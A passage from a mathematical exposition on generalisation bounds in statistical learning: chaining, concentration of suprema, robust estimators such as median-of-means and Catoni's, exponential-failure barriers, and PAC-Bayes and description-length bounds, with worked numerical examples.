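Both integrals run from 0 to ε₀/2. For sub-Gaussian differences, only the square-root integral appears, and the result is Dudley's inequality. Wu and Yang (2026) prove the same kind of bound, with the constants 12√2 and 12, in *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning*.

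The threshold remains but applies separately at each scale. Since ν²/b² = 2 at every distance, the links at radius ε are in the Gaussian regime when log N(ε) ≤ n. Fine scales always violate this condition because N(ε) keeps growing as ε shrinks. But their links are short, so they may add little to the total.

### What the integrals come to

Suppose that the models are the unit ball in d dimensions and that D is at most L times the Euclidean distance. With N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2L/ε)^d, the bound becomes

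E( largest gap ) ≤ L ( 6.2 √(d/n) + 5.0 d/n )

The single-scale argument gave √(d log n / n). Chaining removes the logarithm because the finest covers, which have the most members, involve only the smallest differences.

In the regression example, the difference between two losses is a product of two normal variables. The product of their standard deviations, s, is at most √20 times the distance between the models. A direct calculation gives the sub-gamma condition with v = 2s² and c = 2s, which bounds the expected largest gap by 28√(d/n) + 45d/n. With d = 10, this bound is 3.2 at n = 1,000 and 0.28 at n = 100,000. The single-scale bounds were 4.0 and 0.46, but those hold with 95% confidence, while the chained bounds apply only to the expected value.

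When w₀ = 0, the largest gap in this example is at least about 2√(d/n) + d/n. The linear term is therefore real, and chaining gives a bound of the right form with constants that are too large.

For richer classes, log N(ε) can grow like ε^(−α). For bounded Lipschitz functions of p variables, for instance, α = p. The integral of √log N from 0 to 1 is finite only for α < 2, where it equals 2/(2 − α), while the integral of log N over the same range is finite only for α < 1, where it equals 1/(1 − α).

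The divergence at α = 1 matters less than it seems. If nearby models have nearby losses, as in the step with per-example constants κ, we can stop the chain at some radius η and cover the remaining distance directly, at a cost proportional to η. Up to constants, for α between 1 and 2 the linear part is then

η + η^(1−α) / ((α − 1)n)

which is smallest at η = n^(−1/α), where it equals α/(α − 1) · n^(−1/α). This is the radius at which log N(η) = n, so the best place to stop is where the links leave the Gaussian regime. For α = 1.5 and n = 1,000,000, the square-root part is 0.004 and the linear part is 0.0003.

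### Generic chaining

Dudley's integral takes the worst model at every scale, and the worst model at one scale need not be the worst at another. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining adds up the links of one chain before taking the maximum over models. It fixes the sizes of the successive sets instead of their radii: T₀ has one member and Tₖ has at most 2 to the power 2ᵏ. For a class T and a distance D, define

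γ_α(T, D) = the smallest possible value of sup_w Σ 2^(k/α) D(w, Tₖ)

where D(w, Tₖ) is the distance from w to the nearest member of Tₖ, and the minimum is over all choices of the sets. The factor 2^(k/2) plays the role of √log N and 2ᵏ the role of log N. Up to constants, γ₂ is therefore at most the integral of √log N, and γ₁ at most the integral of log N. Dirksen (2013), in *Tail bounds via generic chaining*, notes that the reverse inequalities fail in general.

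The Bernstein form says that the difference in G between two models exceeds 2D√(u/n) + Du/n with probability at most exp(−u). For differences of this kind, Dirksen proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w,

|G(w) − G(v₀)| ≤ C ( γ₂/√n + γ₁/n ) + c Δ ( √(log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/n )

where Δ is the largest distance between two models, and C and c are universal constants. The number of models affects only γ₂ and γ₁, and the confidence level affects only the terms with Δ. Wu and Yang's direct tail bound instead multiplies everything, including the integrals, by log(2/δ), which is 3.7 at δ = 0.05. Dirksen's constants are large, though. In the purely sub-Gaussian case he estimates C ≤ 86.

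For some classes, a matching lower bound shows that the γ₁ term is necessary. In one example, there are n independent variables with exponential tails, each model is a fixed list of weights, and the weighted sum replaces the gap. Latała and Tkocz (2014), in *A note on suprema of canonical processes based on random variables*, attribute two-sided bounds for such sums to Talagrand and extend them to other variables whose moments grow regularly. *Suprema of canonical Weibull processes* (2015) gives a counterexample with tails heavier than exponential, in which the corresponding upper bound has no matching lower bound.

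Omitting the Gaussian part can make a bound much weaker. *Uniform concentration for α-subexponential random operators* (Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the length of Ax can be from √m times the length of x, for all x in a set T at once, where A is a random matrix with m independent rows. For rows with exponential tails, the bound is a constant times γ₁(T), plus a term for the confidence level. For the unit ball in d dimensions, γ₁ is of order d and γ₂ is of order √d. After division by √m, the guaranteed error is of order d/√m, compared with √(d/m) for sub-Gaussian rows, so the number of rows needed to guarantee a fixed error grows like d² instead of d.

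### A chain that starts close to the best model

A chain's longest links are usually its most expensive. Balázs, Szepesvári and György (2018), in *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization*, avoid them with an extra initial step. Let Y be the excess loss of a model over the best one, so that EY is its excess risk. They assume that for some θ > 0 and some q between 0 and 1, every model satisfies

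E exp( (q·EY − Y)/θ ) ≤ 1

By Markov's inequality, the average of Y over the sample falls below q·EY − t with probability at most exp(−nt/θ). The empirical minimiser has a non-positive average excess loss. If it belongs to a cover of N models, its excess risk is therefore at most

(θ/q) · log(N/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The value of λ is fixed at 1/θ, so this step has no threshold, and the error is linear in log N / n for every N. From there, a chain with short links, or the direct step with κ, extends the bound to the whole class.

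The regression example satisfies the condition with θ = 4 and q = 0.35, by the formula for E exp(−λ · excess loss) in the section on underestimating the risk. With d = 10 and 95% confidence, using one cover and the direct step, the risk of the empirical minimiser is within 1.1 of the best possible at n = 1,000 and within 0.016 at n = 100,000. The one-sided bounds gave 3.7 and 0.42. The new bound consists entirely of the linear term, which had looked like a penalty for exponential tails.

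The condition relies on the variance of the excess loss shrinking with the excess risk. For bounded losses without this property, Balázs and colleagues derive the condition from Hoeffding's calculation, but θ then grows with n and the error returns to order √(log N / n). Earlier results for squared loss also required the kurtosis of the difference u between predictions, E u⁴/(E u²)², to be bounded over the class. A rarely active feature violates this requirement, because a feature that departs from its usual value with probability p has kurtosis of order 1/p. In the result of Balázs and colleagues, the kurtosis appears only inside a logarithm, and they obtain an error of order log n / n in an example with such a feature.

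### Concentration of the largest gap

Another approach treats the largest gap, U, over the class as a single random quantity. It bounds the expectation EU by chaining or any other means, then bounds how far U can rise above EU.

Talagrand proved the basic inequality for bounded losses. If every loss stays within M of its risk, then

P( U ≥ EU + t ) ≤ K exp( −(nt/KM) log(1 + Mt/V) )

where K is a universal constant and V is the expected value of the largest average squared deviation of the loss from its risk. Adamczak describes it as a version of Bennett's inequality for suprema. Olivier Bousquet's later version has explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ,

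U ≤ EU + √( 2(σ² + 2M·EU) log(1/δ) / n ) + M log(1/δ) / (3n)

where σ² is the largest variance of any loss in the class. For a single model EU is zero, and this is Bernstein's inequality. For a larger class, the number of models enters only through EU. Take the regression loss capped at 4, with σ² ≤ 4, n = 1,000 and EU = 0.3. The allowance above EU is 0.20 at δ = 0.05 and 0.44 at δ = 10⁻⁶, however many models the class contains.

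Adamczak extends this to unbounded losses. The envelope F(z) is the largest value, over all models, of the distance between the loss on example z and the risk. Let Mₙ be the ψ₁ norm of the largest of the n values F(z₁), …, F(zₙ), and let U now be the largest gap in either direction. With a slack of 10% in two places, his Theorem 4 implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

U ≤ 1.1·EU + σ √( 2.2 log(4/δ) / n ) + C Mₙ log(4/δ) / n

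The constant C depends only on the slack. The linear term exceeds the square-root term when log(4/δ) is larger than a multiple of nσ²/Mₙ². This condition involves δ rather than δ/N. The theorem also covers sub-Weibull envelopes of order α below 1, with log(4/δ) raised to the power 1/α in the last term.

The proof uses truncation, and splits each loss according to the size of the envelope:

1. Set the level ρ to 8 times the expected value of the largest F(zᵢ). Centre each loss at its risk, and divide it into a part that is zero whenever F(z) > ρ and a remainder that is zero otherwise.
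2. The first part is bounded by ρ, so an inequality of Talagrand's type gives the variance term and a linear term with scale ρ.
3. By Markov's inequality, the largest F(zᵢ) exceeds ρ with probability at most 1/8. On at least 7/8 of samples, the remainder is therefore zero for every model and every example.
4. A sum of independent terms that is usually zero cannot have a large mean unless single terms are large. The Hoffmann-Jørgensen inequality makes this precise, and bounds the expected largest sum of remainders by 8 times the expected value of the largest F(zᵢ).
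5. A theorem of Michel Ledoux and Talagrand then bounds the ψ₁ norm of that largest sum by its mean plus Mₙ, up to a constant, which gives it an exponential tail.

For a single model whose loss is exponential with mean 1, and with n = 1,000, the largest F(zᵢ) averages 6.5, so ρ is 52. The probability that truncation changes any F(zᵢ) is about 10⁻²⁰.

With many parameters, the envelope can make the bound depend on the size of the class again. In the regression example with w₀ = 0 and d = 1,000, the worst loss in the unit ball on an example is (|y| + ‖x‖)², which averages about 1,050. Mₙ is therefore at least 1,500, and at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the envelope term is at least 6.6C, while the largest gap is only between 3 and 5. The constant C is not small either, since Adamczak's lemma for bounded classes alone gives 253 at 10% slack. Dirksen's bound needs only Δ, not an envelope. Here Δ is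 at most about 21 for any d, but the square-root term in Dirksen's bound contains Δ where Adamczak's contains σ.

### Weaker assumptions on the envelope

Maurer and Pontil work with functions of n independent variables that need not be sums. They assume that, when all the variables but one are fixed, the function is sub-exponential in the remaining one, and they derive a Bernstein-type tail from the ψ₁ norms. The largest gap is such a function. If the loss changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ when the example changes from x to x′, then for n ≥ log(1/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

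U ≤ (Rademacher term) + 16eL‖X‖ √( log(1/δ) / n )

where ‖X‖ stands for the ψ₁ norm of the length of an example, and the Rademacher term is twice the class's Rademacher complexity. At δ = 0.05 the condition requires only three examples. The price is that the square-root term depends on the length of the whole example, not on the variance of any loss. Take the linear losses w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, d = 1,000 standard normal inputs and n = 1,000,000. The largest gap is about √(d/n) = 0.03, but the square-root term is about 2.4.

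Lederer and van de Geer (2014), in *New concentration inequalities for suprema of empirical processes*, assume only that the envelope has a finite pth moment, at most Mᵖ. They too truncate, and one consequence of their theorem is that U exceeds 2EU by at most

72M / n^(1−1/p) + 4σ/√n

on average. With p = 4 and n = 10,000, this is 0.072M + 0.04σ. The guarantee weakens quickly at high confidence, since only Markov's inequality turns it into a probability, but it has to hold for only one quantity, the supremum.

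For a class of N models with p ≥ 2, Lederer and van de Geer also use the bound EU ≤ M√(8 log(2N)/n), which holds for every N. The proof multiplies each centred loss by a random sign. Once the sample is fixed, only the signs are random, so the signed sums are sub-Gaussian and λ has no upper limit. But M is the root mean square of the largest centred loss over all N models, and it can grow with N. For the earlier 201¹⁰⁰⁰ models with independent exponential losses, M is about 5,300. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 35,000, while the largest gap is about 7.4. When all models share an envelope of moderate size, M does not grow with N, and the formula gives a square-root bound for any N.

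### Truncation in use

Adamczak's Mₙ can be larger than the norm of one envelope value by a factor of order log n. Wu and Yang avoid that factor when the concern is underestimation and the loss can be very negative, as minus the logarithm of a probability density can. They raise the loss to −L wherever it is lower. This increases each loss by at most χ, which is the size of the envelope of the negative parts when that exceeds L, and zero otherwise. Since χ is the same for all models, one Bernstein inequality for the average of χ covers the entire class. Bousquet's inequality applies to the truncated losses because they are bounded below. If the envelope has norm 1, L = 6.4 keeps the expected value of χ below 0.025.

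A recent application concerns flow matching, a way of training generative models in which a network learns the velocities that carry random noise to data. The training loss is the squared error of the predicted velocity, so sub-Gaussian data make it sub-exponential. Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, keep only the examples whose noise and data vectors both have length at most M, where

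M² = 4cσ² ( d log 5 + x + log(4n²) )

Here cσ² describes the sub-Gaussian tails, and exp(−x) is the allowed failure probability. The term d log 5 comes from covering the unit sphere in d dimensions with balls of radius ½. With probability at least 1 − exp(−x)/n, no example in the sample exceeds M, so the truncated and original empirical risks are equal.

The loss is bounded on the truncated domain, so a Talagrand-type inequality applies without any threshold on log N. The variance of the excess loss is at most a multiple of the excess risk, plus a term for the misfit between the best network and the true velocities. For a network with P parameters, the statistical error is therefore of order L²P/n up to logarithms, plus 8 times the misfit, where L is the steepest slope of the truncated loss. Apart from the misfit, the number of examples needed to bring the generated distribution within ε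 of the true one grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier analyses.

Truncation weakens the bound through L, which grows in proportion to M. For standard normal noise and data with d = 10, n = 100,000 and x = 3, M is about 19, although a typical vector has length 3.2. For the simplest flow-matching schedule, L² is then at least 5,900, so a network with 500,000 parameters would need billions of examples before the bound became informative. Sahoo and colleagues also trained four-layer networks of width 512 on synthetic data in 2 to 32 dimensions. With the simplest schedule, the measured excess error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n in every case, as the theorem predicts.

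## Does a robust estimate of the risk remove the threshold?

One loss of size nt raises the average of n losses by t. This sensitivity to single examples produces the exponential regime, which is therefore a property of the average rather than of the loss. Other estimators of the risk, computed from the same n losses, limit the influence of any one example, and their square-root error bounds require only a finite variance σ².

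### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator, described by Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin in 1983, splits the n losses of a fixed model into k blocks of m = n/k, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. A very large loss distorts the average of its own block, but the median hardly moves as long as most blocks are unaffected.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof. Each block average has variance σ²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses the risk by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. The expected number of such blocks is at most k/4, and by Hoeffding's inequality the number reaches k/2 with probability at most exp(−k/8). Taking k = 8 log(1/δ) blocks, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

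| median-of-means − R | ≤ σ √( 32 log(1/δ) / n )

Hoeffding's inequality applies here because it bounds a count of blocks, and each block contributes 0 or 1 however large its losses are.

The bound applies even to the log-normal loss exp(Z), which has variance 4.67 but isn't sub-exponential. For a million models with this loss, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a union bound needs 135 blocks and limits the error to 0.50 for all the models at once. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the plain averages, limits the error only to 97.

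### Catoni's estimator

The constant √32 is four times the √2 that a normal variable would give. Olivier Catoni's estimator of 2012 nearly closes this gap. The plain average is the number y that solves Σ(ℓᵢ − y) = 0, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Catoni solves

Σ ψ( a(ℓᵢ − y) ) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x)

The function ψ grows only logarithmically, so a huge loss has little influence. It also keeps the Chernoff method working, because E exp(ψ(aX)) is at most 1 + aEX + a²EX²/2. This is finite for every a > 0 if X has a finite variance, whereas E exp(aX) can be infinite. With the best a, the error is at most

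σ √( 2 log(1/δ) / (n − 2 log(1/δ)) )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that n > 2 log(1/δ). For the million log-normal models, the permitted error falls from 0.50 to 0.13.

The best a depends on σ². An upper bound on σ² can be used instead, and it then replaces σ² in the error too. Finding such a bound from the sample requires an extra assumption. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) estimates the variance using median-of-means. Its lower bound on the variance holds for every distribution with finite variance, but its upper bound holds only for a restricted class. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) studies estimators that, like Catoni's, are solutions to an equation of this kind. For some classes of heavy-tailed distributions, it finds estimators whose error matches, to leading order, a lower bound on the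 error of any estimator.

### The exp(−cn) barrier

Median-of-means can't use more blocks than there are examples, so with k = 8 log(1/δ) it covers only δ ≥ exp(−n/8), which is 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ at n = 1,000. At that limit each block holds one example and the estimate is the sample median, which is near 0.69 for the exponential loss with mean 1. *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under $\ell_p$ Norms* (2026) treats the sample median as a separate case in its proof. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) uses only about log(1/δ) blocks and reaches δ = exp(1 − n/2), with a constant of 7.7 instead of 5.7.

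Devroye and colleagues also prove that no estimator can get far below this level. For any L ≥ √2 and n ≥ 3, no estimator has an error of at most

t = Lσ √( (1 + log(1/δ)) / n )

with probability 1 − δ for all distributions with finite variance, if δ = exp(1 − 5L²n). This is true even of an estimator built for that one δ. Their hard cases are Laplace distributions, with density ½ exp(−|x − c|) around a centre c. These are themselves sub-exponential, so assuming exponential tails wouldn't lower the barrier.

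The idea of the proof is that no sample can rule out a nearby centre with more than exponential certainty. Take Laplace distributions centred at 0, t and 2t, and draw the sample from the middle one. The estimate is either at least t or below t, and one of these has probability at least ½. Suppose it is the former. Moving the centre by t changes the density of one example by a factor of at most exp(t), and the density of n examples by at most exp(nt). If the true centre is 0, the estimate is therefore still at least t with probability at least ½ exp(−nt), and its error is then at least t. The other case is symmetric, so δ must be at least about ½ exp(−nt). But t grows only like the square root of log(1/δ), so this fails once log(1/δ) is well above 2L²n. (The published proof compares the two outer distributions directly and omits a factor of √2. With that factor restored, the direct comparison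 no longer gives a contradiction for δ = exp(1 − 5L²n), but the version with a middle distribution does.)

A loss that is never negative has the same problem. Let one loss equal c with probability 1 − p and 2c otherwise, and let another equal c with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. Their risks differ by 2cp, but with probability (1 − p)ⁿ every example has loss c and no estimator can distinguish them. Choosing p so that this probability is 2δ, we find that for at least one of the losses the error is at least

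σ √( (1/2δ)^(1/n) − 1 )

with probability at least δ. This is about σ√(log(1/2δ)/n) when log(1/2δ) is much smaller than n, and grows exponentially in log(1/δ)/n after that.

*Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (Degenne and Mathieu, 2024) shows that the best possible error in this range is close to σ√(exp(2 log(1/δ)/n) − 1) when δ is much smaller than 1/n. It also constructs an estimator that nearly achieves this error but is hard to compute. For the class with 1,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, log(2N/δ) was 5,307. At the confidence level that the union bound gives each model, these results put the best guarantee for all finite-variance distributions between 141 and 205 standard deviations. For the plain average of an exponential loss, the guarantee is 7.4 standard deviations. With δ this far below the barrier, knowing that the tails are exponential improves the guarantee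 more than any robust estimator can.

### What a cover gains

With a confidence level of δ/N for each model, median-of-means needs 8 log(N/δ) blocks. The sample-size condition therefore changes from n ≥ 2(b/ν)² log(2N/δ) to

n ≥ 8 log(N/δ)

A robust estimate of the risk removes the factor (b/ν)², but log N still can't exceed n/8, so the number of parameters d can grow only in proportion to n.

The factor matters for the earlier loss that is 1 on 99% of examples and larger on the rest. That loss has b = 1 and σ = 0.07. With log(2N/δ) = 1,004, the condition requires about 8,000 examples instead of 200,800. The table gives the permitted errors.

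| n | Average, exact exponent | Median-of-means | Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.51 | none | none |
| 20,000 | 0.055 | 0.089 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 200,800 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

At n = 20,000, the error bound for Catoni's estimator is 0.024, about half the 0.047 that the plain averages of independent models would actually reach. Replacing the average therefore reduces the error, at least when σ is known. Median-of-means has no threshold here either, but its constant is so large that the plain average has the better bound in every row. Median-of-means can have the better bound only if b is more than about 16σ, which follows from comparing 5.66σ√(log N/n) with b log N/n and using n ≥ 8 log N. For example, if the loss exceeds 1 on only 0.01% of examples, σ falls to 0.007 and b stays at 1. At n = 20,000, the bound for median-of-means is then 0.009,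 and the two-regime bound for the average is 0.050.

When b is close to ν, median-of-means has no advantage over the average. For the exponential loss with n = 1,000 and a cover at radius 0.01, median-of-means supports 23 parameters, compared with 46 for the average.

The step from the cover to the whole class also works block by block, with the same per-example constants κ as before. Call a block bad for a cover member v if its average loss misses R(v) by more than σ√(8/m), or if its average κ exceeds 8Eκ. Each of these has probability at most 1/8, so the proof for a single model goes through with the same 1/4. With k = 8 log(N/δ) blocks, the estimate is within

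8σ √( log(N/δ) / n ) + 9ε Eκ

of the risk for every model in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here κ needs only a finite mean. In the regression example with d = 10, n = 100,000 and a radius of 0.0003, the total is 1.8, compared with 0.46 for the plain average.

Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, prove a more general theorem that also covers losses with infinite variance. Their approximating set may depend on the sample and may fail on a small fraction of the blocks. When the variance is finite, estimating every risk to within ε takes a number of examples of order (σ²/ε²) log(N/δ), with no scale parameter. They did not optimise the constants, and the theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks of 102,400σ²/ε² examples each, which is over 700 million examples even for ε = σ.

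### A different estimator for each confidence level

Both the number of blocks and Catoni's a depend on δ, so the modeller must fix the size of the cover before computing any estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that some dependence on δ is unavoidable. For any L ≥ 50 and any n, no single estimator has an error of at most Lσ√(log(2/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ at both δ₁ = 1/(2e√(L³+1)) and δ₂ = 2 exp(−L⁴/4) for all distributions with finite variance. At L = 50, δ₁ is about 0.0005 and δ₂ is about exp(−1,560,000).

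The proof compares two kinds of sample, each consisting of n Poisson variables, which count rare events. The variables have mean 1/n in one kind and c/n in the other, where c = L³ + 1. Among samples whose counts add up to c, both kinds have the same distribution, so the estimate does too. When the mean is c/n, a total of c is fairly common, and the guarantee at δ₁ forces the estimate close to c/n on at least half of the samples with that total. When the mean is 1/n, a total of c is very rare, but its probability is still far greater than δ₂. On those samples the estimate is near c/n just as often, which violates the guarantee at δ₂.

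More information about the loss can remove the estimator's dependence on δ. Devroye and colleagues construct a single estimator that works for all δ down to 4 exp(1 − n/2) when the variance is known up to a constant factor. If the third moment is finite, median-of-means with about √n blocks works for all δ above exp(−c√n), for some constant c. That range is enough for one model, but it covers only classes with log N up to order √n, which are far smaller than the sample could otherwise support.

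### Training on a robust objective

A uniform bound on a robust estimate applies to every model in the class, including one that ordinary training selected. To bound that model's risk, the modeller only has to compute its median-of-means loss on the training data. Guaranteeing that the selected model is close to the best in the class is harder, because the argument for empirical risk minimisation requires the selected model to minimise the same estimate that the bound controls.

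The theorem by Høgsgaard and Paudice covers direct minimisation of the median-of-means risk. Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, consider this approach hard to control because the median is not linear, and compare models in pairs instead. Their procedure for squared loss splits the sample into three parts. It uses the first to estimate the distance between each pair of models, which determines which pairs can be compared. It uses the second to estimate the difference in risk for those pairs by median-of-means and select a set of qualifiers, and the third to decide among them. The one-sided inequalities did not remove the threshold for such differences in risk.

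The gain is largest in linear regression with heavy-tailed noise. There, least squares can guarantee an error in the weights of order σ√(d/n)/δ, where σ² is now the noise variance, while the tournament reaches order σ√(d/n) with probability 1 − 2 exp(−cd) if the inputs satisfy a mild moment condition. However, the tournament requires the noise level and the target accuracy to be specified, and comparing all pairs is impractical for a large class. Lerasle's *Selected topics on robust statistical learning theory* (2019) describes a neater version that picks the model whose worst median-of-means comparison with any other model is smallest. If plain averages replace the medians of means, this is exactly empirical risk minimisation. The guarantees for the median-of-means version again stop at a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with n. Lugosi and Mendelson show that such a limit is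 unavoidable for a wide range of classes, where every learning procedure fails with probability at least exp(−cn) for some target.

Truncating the loss is easier to combine with ordinary gradient training. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Robust Statistical Learning under Infinite Variance Assumption*, minimise

(1/(na)) Σ ψ(a ℓᵢ(w))

plus a penalty on the size of the weights, for functions ψ like Catoni's. With Catoni's own ψ, the Chernoff method and the union bound show that this objective is within

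√( 2M₂ log(2N/δ) / n )

of the risk for all N models, where M₂ is the largest second moment Eℓ² in the class. This matches Maurer's one-sided bound, but it holds in both directions. It does not contradict the barrier, because here too the permitted error is larger than the risk once log(2N/δ) exceeds n/2. Truncating the raw loss in this way therefore exchanges an invalid bound for a vacuous one. For the loss that is almost always 1, the permitted error at n = 20,000 is again 0.32, over ten times that of Catoni's estimator, which centres the losses before truncating them.

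Xu and colleagues therefore need the number of parameters to grow more slowly than n/log n, unless only a few weights are non-zero. With a finite moment of order β between 1 and 2, their excess risk is of order (d log n/n)^((β−1)/β). *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) applies truncated losses to transformers whose inputs have heavy tails with index β > 2. Truncation adds a bias to the bound, and balancing this bias against the random error gives a rate of roughly n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)), which is n^(−1/3) at β = 2.5.

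## Does measuring dependence on the data, instead of counting models, remove the threshold?

The number of models N enters the union bound even if training returns nearly the same model on every sample. If training ignored the sample, the bound for one fixed model would apply, however large the class. Most training depends on the sample to some degree, so we can measure how strongly the selected model depends on it and use that quantity in place of log N. The threshold remains, but it now applies to the measured dependence, so a large class does not necessarily exceed it.

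### Mutual information

Treat training as a rule that turns each sample into a probability distribution P over models, from which we draw the model W. A deterministic rule puts all the probability on one model. The relative entropy of P to another distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = E_P log( P(W)/Q(W) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P concentrates on models that Q considers unlikely. For any function g, applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm gives

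E_P g(W) ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q exp(g(W))

This is half of Gibbs' variational principle. It turns a statement about models drawn from a fixed Q into one about models drawn from a P that depends on the data.

Let Q be the distribution of W averaged over all samples, and take g(w) = nλ(R_n(w) − R(w)). On average over samples, the first term on the right is the mutual information I between the sample and the selected model. The average of the second term is at most the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm is concave. Since Q does not depend on the sample, we can average over samples first, for each fixed w. If every model's loss is sub-exponential with parameters (ν, b), this average is at most exp(nλ²ν²/2). Therefore

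E( R_n(W) − R(W) ) ≤ I/(nλ) + λν²/2 for 0 < λ ≤ 1/b

The best λ is √(2I/n)/ν, if it is allowed. Otherwise we use λ = 1/b. The result is

- ν√(2I/n) if I/n ≤ ν²/(2b²)
- bI/n + ν²/(2b) if I/n is larger

This is the earlier bound on the expected largest gap, with I in place of log N. For a finite class I is at most log N, so the new bound is never worse. With exponential losses of mean 1, ν² = b = 2 and n = 1,000, the Gaussian regime ends at 250 nats, or about 361 bits. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.)

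The threshold remains when training depends on the sample as strongly as the class permits. Suppose a rule selects the model with the largest empirical risk from the earlier class of N = 201¹⁰⁰⁰ models with independent exponential losses. By symmetry, every model is equally likely to be selected, so the mutual information I is exactly log N. The selected model has the largest gap in the class, which the square-root formula understates, so the linear regime is needed for mutual information too.

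Ordinary least squares illustrates the opposite problem. Its weights vary continuously with the data, so the mutual information is infinite, although the gap is small when n is much larger than d. Adding noise to the weights makes it finite. Suppose we add an independent normal variable with variance 1/n to each fitted weight, and shrink the result to length 1 if it has left the unit ball. Shrinking cannot increase the mutual information, and a normal variable has the largest entropy for a given variance, so

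I ≤ (d/2) log( 1 + n/(n − d − 1) )

With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the dependence on the data is 3.5 nats, whereas log N for a cover at radius 0.003 is up to 65. The worst model in the ball has ν = 10 and b = 20, so the expected gap is at most 0.84. The true expected gap, before shrinking, is about 0.02. The Gaussian regime now extends to about 285 parameters instead of 19. But at 285 parameters the bound is 5, which equals the largest risk in the ball, and the noise adds 0.285 to the risk.

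### PAC-Bayes bounds

A bound on the expected gap doesn't cover the sample at hand, and the modeller usually cannot compute I. PAC-Bayes bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ and use the relative entropy for the observed sample. This compares P, called the posterior, with a prior Q that the modeller fixes before seeing the data. Neither P nor Q has to come from Bayesian inference.

The proof again starts from Gibbs' principle, now with nλ(R(w) − R_n(w)). The term log E_Q exp(g) depends on the sample but not on the posterior, so a single use of Markov's inequality covers every posterior at once. Suppose that log E exp(λ(R − ℓ)) ≤ ψ(λ) for every model and every λ in some interval starting at zero. For each fixed λ in the interval, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior then satisfies

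E_P R(W) ≤ E_P R_n(W) + ( D(P‖Q) + log(1/δ) )/(nλ) + ψ(λ)/λ

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) credits this theorem to Banerjee and Montúfar. If Q is uniform over N models and P selects one of them, D(P‖Q) is log N and we recover the union bound. Choosing a Q that better predicts the result of training lowers D(P‖Q), and a bad choice can make it larger than log N.

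The best λ depends on D(P‖Q), and therefore on the data, but the theorem requires λ to be chosen in advance. Some earlier papers substituted the best λ anyway, which the proof does not allow. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues instead divide the samples into n groups according to the value of D(P‖Q) rounded up to a whole number. Within a group the best λ is known to within rounding, and a union bound over the groups replaces log(1/δ) by log(en/δ). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this raises the term from 3.0 to 10.9. When D(P‖Q) exceeds n, their theorem bounds the risk only by its largest possible value, but a variant covers that case with a slightly larger logarithm.

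For a (ν, b) loss, let y = (D(P‖Q) + log(en/δ))/n. The permitted error is ν√(2y) up to y = ν²/(2b²), as before, and b·y + ν²/(2b) above it. Because of an algebraic slip, the published corollary gives (b + 1)y for the upper range, which is too small just above the threshold whenever b > 1. With ν² = b = 2 and y just above 0.25, it gives about 0.75 instead of about 1.

When the loss is non-negative and we only fear underestimating the risk, the calculation behind Maurer's inequality applies and no upper limit on λ is needed. An appendix by Rivasplata and colleagues proves that for every fixed λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

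E_P R(W) ≤ E_P R_n(W) + ( D(P‖Q) + log(1/δ) )/(nλ) + λM₂/2

where M₂ is the largest second moment Eℓ² of any model's loss. They then insert the best λ to get a rate of 1/√n, but that λ again depends on the data through D(P‖Q).

The bound is not very sensitive to the choice of λ. Let B = D(P‖Q) + log(1/δ), and suppose the modeller chooses the λ that would be optimal if B were equal to a guess B₀. The bound is then larger than the optimum by the factor ½(√(B/B₀) + √(B₀/B)). A guess that is wrong by a factor of 4 makes the bound 25% larger, and one that is wrong by a factor of 100 makes it about five times as large. The modeller can also fix a grid of λ values in advance and take a union bound over it.

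The bound has no threshold, but even with the best λ it is informative only if B is below nR²/(2M₂), as is Maurer's inequality with a union bound.

### Description length

The relative entropy of a single selected model to a continuous prior is infinite. Randomising the weights, as in the least-squares example, avoids this, as does rounding them so that each model has a finite description in a code fixed before training.

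Suppose each model h has a description of |h| bits, and no description is the beginning of another. Then, by Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all models is at most 1. We can therefore give each model a failure probability of δ · 2^(−|h|), and the union bound holds with |h| log 2 in place of log N. This term is the same for a model with a billion parameters as for a small one if both have 300-bit descriptions.

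The simplest case is a classifier that makes no errors on the sample. A fixed model with error rate ε gets n examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn). Setting this equal to the model's share of δ gives the bound in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026): with probability at least 1 − δ, every model without training errors has an error rate of at most

( |h| log 2 + log(1/δ) ) / n

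For a 1,000-bit description and 100,000 examples, this is 0.7% at δ = 0.05.

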